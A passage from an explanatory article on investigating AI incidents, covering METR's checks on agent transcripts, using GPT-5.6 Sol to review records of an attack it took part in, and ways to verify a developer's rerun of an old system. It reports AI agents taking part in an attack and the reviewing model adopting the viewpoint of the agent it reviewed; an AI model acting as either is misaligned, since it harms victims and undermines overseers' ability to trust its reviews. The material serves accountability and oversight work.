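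METR also checked whether the new set was complete. It picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. From the results, it estimated that the agents in its set wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. An outsider can use this kind of check on any developer's data if two sets of records should match.

Investigators who use AI to read the records also depend on that AI. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, although the same model had taken part in the attack. Its cyber classifiers initially interfered with the work, and OpenAI had to turn them off. METR found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. An independent investigator would do better to check important findings with a model from another developer, if confidentiality rules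 allow it.

The investigator and the developer could divide the work of a rerun. The investigator would choose the alterations, write the rule for classifying replies and finalize both before the first run. The developer's engineers would run the prompts on an isolated copy of the old system and hand over every raw reply, but they could still load the wrong version by mistake or on purpose.

To guard against that, the investigator could mix in prompts for which users or customers had saved many replies at the time of the incident, without telling the developer which ones. If the restored system gives the same kinds of replies about as often as the original did, it is probably close to the original. If the rates differ, the investigator should find out why before drawing any conclusion about the incident. The test works best with replies the developer has never seen, because the developer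 could tune a copy to imitate replies it knows.

For serious incidents, Ezell and colleagues suggest that investigators work on site or through a special API. They cite the British and American safety institutes' testing of OpenAI's o1 model before its release as an example of such cooperation. Access after an incident is harder to arrange, because the developer may face lawsuits and has often started changing the system.

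A developer's own rerun may be enough for an ordinary software fault, especially if the company publishes the details, as Anthropic did with Claude Code, and others can repeat the test. If the result will determine who pays for serious harm, an outsider should at least choose the tests and receive the raw replies. According to The Decoder, METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so the developer would have to keep the old system working for at least that long.
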